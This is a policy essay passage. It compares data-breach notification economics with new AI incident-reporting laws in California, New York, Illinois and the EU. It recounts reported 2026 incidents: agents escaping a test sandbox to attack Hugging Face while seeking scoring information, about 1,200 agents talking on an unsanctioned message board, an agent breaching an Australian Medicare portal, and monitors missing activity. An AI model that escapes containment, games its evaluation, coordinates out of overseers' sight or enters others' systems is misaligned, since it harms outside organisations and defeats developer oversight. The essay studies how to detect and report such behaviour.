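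Raising the maximum penalty would not solve the problem, because an audit cannot show whether the firm hid the breach or never noticed it. In their illustrations, Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss a fifth of their breaches, an assumption they consider optimistic. An honest firm with a 10% chance of an audit then has a 2% chance, each time it suffers a breach, of paying the €50 million for something it did not know about, which is an expected cost of €1 million. A heavier penalty deters more firms from hiding breaches, but it also punishes firms more for breaches they missed, and it can push firms to spend more on security than the extra protection is worth to society.

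Laube and Böhme conclude that a duty to report to an authority, backed by audits, benefits society only if breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs little, firms detect most of their breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. Audits are also expensive. If the penalty equalled the disclosure cost, the regulator would have to audit half of all firms, which in Germany would have meant more than 40,000 audits of companies with over 50 employees.

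Nieuwesteeg and Faure made a similar calculation for the Netherlands, where the regulator had 132,000 organisations to supervise. They assumed that an audit would find only half of the hidden breaches, since firms can delete their logs. The regulator would need 1,320 auditors to give a firm that hid a breach a 10% chance of being caught, but it had fewer than 73 staff. With a quarter of them auditing, it could check about 0.27% of organisations a year, so the chance of catching a hidden breach would be about 0.14%. The penalty in the example would then have to be around €3.6 billion.

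The model is too pessimistic in some respects. It leaves out harm to customers, the main cost in the 2008 report's argument, and counting it would strengthen the case for the law. Regulators also learn of breaches without audits, from journalists, security researchers, victims and whistleblowers. And many firms do report breaches. Dutch organisations sent 37,413 notices in the early GDPR figures, when the risk of an audit must have been tiny. Some firms obey the law without calculating the odds of being caught, and others may report because a confidential notice to a regulator does them little harm.

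That last possibility is a problem for the 2008 report, because a public register would make disclosure more damaging to firms. This would give them a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but also to hide the ones they have. Nieuwesteeg and Faure suggest that the authority encourage reporting by offering firms practical help with the breach, which they call a "digital first aid kit".

### Whether notices are worth their cost

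The economists Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin argue in *Much Ado About Notification* that the costs of these laws may exceed the benefits. Few people whose data leak become victims of fraud, so the average recipient gains little from a notice. But recipients spend time checking their accounts, banks replace cards that nobody would have misused, and firms may spend too much on security to avoid having to send notices.

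In an example from Nieuwesteeg and Faure, each recipient spends ten minutes on a notice and values that time at €18 an hour. The cost is then €3 per person, or €300,000 for a breach affecting 100,000 people. The notices would cover that cost if they helped one recipient in a hundred avoid a loss of €300. That seems achievable when card numbers are stolen, but unlikely when the breach exposes passwords to a website people no longer use.

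Nieuwesteeg and Faure doubt that overspending on security is a serious problem, because firms usually spend too little. They worry more about notification fatigue. Each trivial notice makes people less likely to read later ones, which reduces the value of important notices. Reports that go only to an authority avoid this problem.

Other critics doubt that people act on the notices. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that people can change a password or block a card, but can do little about a leaked medical record. Many lack the knowledge to protect themselves, or underestimate the danger. A notice can still be useful if it reaches somebody better placed to act, such as a bank that can watch thousands of accounts for suspicious payments.

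People also rarely change provider. In 2014, hackers obtained the payment details of about 54 million customers of the American retailer Home Depot. Yangfan Liang and Telang found that most of these customers stayed, even where a competitor had a shop nearby. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, however, found that hospitals lost a significant number of patients over the three years after a breach if there were alternatives. Many people cannot easily leave an employer, a university, or a social network that all their friends use.

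If customers seldom leave after a breach, the hope in the 2008 report that careless firms would lose business to careful ones seems too optimistic. But keeping those customers can be expensive. Home Depot spent about $300 million on measures that apparently persuaded its customers to stay, and a firm that expects such costs has a reason to prevent the next breach. Lawsuits can add to the cost in the United States, but they are a weaker threat in Europe, where victims rarely sue over a breach and courts tend not to award large damages.

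## The same argument applied to AI incidents

California, New York and Illinois now require by law that developers of the most powerful AI models report certain failures to the state, and the EU's AI Act contains similar duties. The case for such laws closely resembles the one Anderson and colleagues made for breach notification, but there is no documented evidence that it derives from theirs. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) calls for stronger reporting laws without mentioning Anderson or the 2008 report. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, doesn't list the report among its references either, but it includes California's breach law among eleven reporting systems that an AI regulator could learn from.

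### Shared reasoning

In an AI incident, an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way that shows a serious risk of harm. As with breaches, the company that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment, while its competitors benefit from the lessons. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this "a classic collective action problem", since no developer can trust the others to share their incidents in return. It suggests that developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires disclosure.

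The information asymmetry now lies mainly between companies and governments, rather than between firms and their customers. Arnold and Llerena worry that officials must write rules for a technology that its developers understand far better than they do. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has warned publicly that advanced AI poses biosecurity risks. The evidence came from the company's unpublished internal studies, so legislators had to decide how far to trust the warning without seeing them.

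Akerlof's point about average quality also applies to AI developers. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm the least responsible one produces. A careful developer then gains little from its care, just as the owner of a good used car can't get a full price for it.

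Existing statistics on AI incidents have some of the faults that the 2008 report found in security figures. The OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a rise may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that the press has become more interested. Self-driving cars are an exception because California makes every company that tests them on public roads report collisions and also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. McGregor's database, which relies on press reports, held only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the average report came 170 days after the event.

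A legal duty does not guarantee full reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that voluntary reporting in healthcare had also missed incidents and had produced figures that researchers could not compare. The California report and CSET both recommend compulsory reports from some companies alongside voluntary reports from other people.

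### What the laws require

The EU has two separate duties to report AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It has applied since August 2026, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that later amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The other duty covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) criticises it for setting no fixed deadline.

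California's SB 53 was the first of the three American laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 followed on 6 July, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported. All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
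|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Varies with the type of incident | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
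| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

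The three states define a critical safety incident identically. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, gives four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
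- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

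Only the deception category can therefore apply before anyone suffers harm. Politics probably explains much of this. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Gailmard and colleagues also make a practical argument for a high threshold. They advise regulators to start with a few clearly defined, severe events, because too many minor reports would hide the important ones.

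Even so, the threshold is much higher than in the state's own breach law, which applies whether or not fraud follows. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not be reportable on its own. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law covers only mass casualties and huge losses, governments will learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn anyway.

The public will learn even less, because California and Illinois exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymised totals. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's is due two years later. An incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California, whether it involved internal use of the model. The 2008 report called for a public register that would also include the method of attack.

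The penalties are small for companies of this size. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time it fails to report, and up to $3 million after that. Under Laube and Böhme's condition for honest reporting, a $1 million fine works only if reporting costs the developer no more than $1 million when the chance of discovery is 50%, or $9 million when it is 90%. The law's whistleblower protections raise the chance of discovery, and confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting, but a fine this small could not make a developer reveal something that would cost it hundreds of millions.

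### Two incidents in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to harmoniousdiscourse, in *The Courtesy Regime*, the company didn't know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. They ran on two of its models, one unreleased, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some safety filters turned off. The test was supposed to take place in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

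Like the fraud victims in the 2008 report, Hugging Face could not trace the source of the harm. Yet Arnold and Llerena argue that state law may not have required OpenAI to report anything. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct the law is meant to address, but this one was far from causing 50 deaths.

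METR has since reduced some of the uncertainty by finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, which strengthens the argument that they subverted OpenAI's controls. But that finding took an outside investigation, and a developer has to decide whether to report long before one is finished. Arnold and Llerena likewise object that the law requires a developer to establish facts that the report is supposed to help uncover. Only California's law was in force at the time, so the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference.

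In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

News of even a reportable incident of this kind might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 sends reports to California's emergency office, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments or require the developer to tell the organisation that its model attacked. Ordinary breach laws also leave a gap, because they put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, who may not have noticed the intruder. Requiring developers to warn any outsider whose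 systems their models enter would fill that gap, and would be closer to the original purpose of breach notification than anything in the three state laws.

### What voluntary disclosure shows

OpenAI nevertheless disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and Anthropic had described four in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. Companies sometimes reveal damaging facts even when they have no clear duty to, so it is too simple to predict that they will stay silent.

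Companies may disclose AI incidents for several reasons. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so somebody else might have traced it to OpenAI. A company that presents itself as careful may also gain trust by admitting a failure, and can give its own account first. Outsiders still can't tell how many incidents stayed secret, because they can count only the ones they hear about. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public often waited months to learn of them.

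These incentives may also change. After Anthropic revealed in 2025 that attackers had misused its model Claude, the Takshashila Institution asked in *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) whether a publicly listed company would do the same. Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state could hardly have sued if nobody had identified the attacker. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, which is a good argument for making reporting mandatory.

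### Where the comparison with data breaches weakens

A firm that loses a database usually has a list of the people in it, but an AI developer may not know who was affected by an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that even the number of users harmed may be hard to assess when a report is due. And if a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, there are no victims to notify. Helping victims protect themselves was half of the original case for breach laws, but notification letters can do little for many AI incidents. The case for reporting these incidents therefore rests on what regulators and other developers learn, and on the pressure that publicity creates.

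AI incidents are also harder to define. The OECD's definition requires harm, whereas Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused it. An incident involving an agent may have no single moment at which something went wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues describe agent incidents as sequences of reasoning steps, memory use and actions in other software, and warn that somebody could tamper with an agent so gradually that the company deletes the early logs before anyone notices. The EU requires companies to keep these logs for only six months. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and collect unnecessary information. His objection is fair against a duty to report every odd output, but weaker against a duty triggered by something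 people can observe, such as a model entering somebody else's computer without permission.

Developers also miss some of what their systems do. *Deviant Machines* (2026) lists several known undercounts. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Outside researchers later found agent activity from March, two months earlier than any previously known, and possibly from November 2025.

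Laube and Böhme's problem of telling concealment from ignorance therefore applies here too. The dates of the Medicare case alone do not show whether OpenAI knew about the breach in June or discovered it later. The laws may even reward ignorance. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that monitors less will discover less. Illinois starts its 72 hours when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay by declining to reach a conclusion, but somebody still has to look for the facts. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in reporting duties tied to risk assessments, and recommend minimum standards for the assessments. The same reasoning supports minimum standards for monitoring. Some ignorance is unavoidable, though. When somebody else has modified the model, New York lets the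 developer describe the limits of its knowledge, according to a memo by the governor quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Finally, a detailed report can help attackers, since it may explain how to manipulate an agent that thousands of other companies still use. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also feared that the reports would leak sensitive data and that the reporting system itself would be attacked. In software security, the partial answer is to fix a flaw before publishing it. These risks justify delaying a report and redacting some of it, but not permanently hiding the fact that an incident happened.

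### Confidential reports or public names

Anderson admired aviation for its open investigations of crashes, but aviation also has a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator. The system protects people who report from civil liability and from penalties such as losing their flying certificates, and outsiders see only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with significantly improving safety culture. They suggest similar protection for AI developers that report promptly and openly, unless the developer was wilfully negligent.

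Under this approach, developers lose almost nothing by reporting, so they have little reason to hide incidents or avoid looking for them. Public naming gives them a reason to do both, and it does the most harm to the companies with the best monitoring, since they find the most to report.

Supporters of publicity reply that a report won't deter a developer if it does the developer no harm, whereas the 2008 argument relied on disclosure being painful. A confidential report puts pressure on a developer only if the regulator acts on it, and Arnold and Llerena fear that reports will sit in state agencies with limited authority. They add that outside experts, many writing on blogs and social media, contributed a great deal to understanding the Hugging Face attack. Gailmard and colleagues, who compared eleven systems, also value access to data. All eleven release at least some, and researchers have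 used the US drug regulator's public database to find dangerous drug interactions.

The two sides also disagree about lawsuits. Thierer thinks reporting could invite them. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, answers that a company which took part and acted on what it learned could show a court that it had behaved reasonably. This defense may help a company that fixed its problems, but it would help little if the company's report revealed that it had ignored earlier warnings.

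Aviation offers only limited support for keeping AI incidents secret. Its confidential reporting system mostly protects individuals who admit to mistakes, and it exists alongside public investigations of crashes that nobody could hide. There are also so few frontier AI developers that an anonymous yearly summary would either let readers guess the company or leave out so much that they learned little.

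Jeanmarie and Gailmard and colleagues would require reports of the most serious incidents and make reports of lesser ones voluntary. A similar rule could make reports public if the incident affected anyone outside the company and confidential if it did not. OpenAI would then have had to report the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches publicly under its own name, but could have confidentially reported an agent that it caught before the agent left the sandbox.
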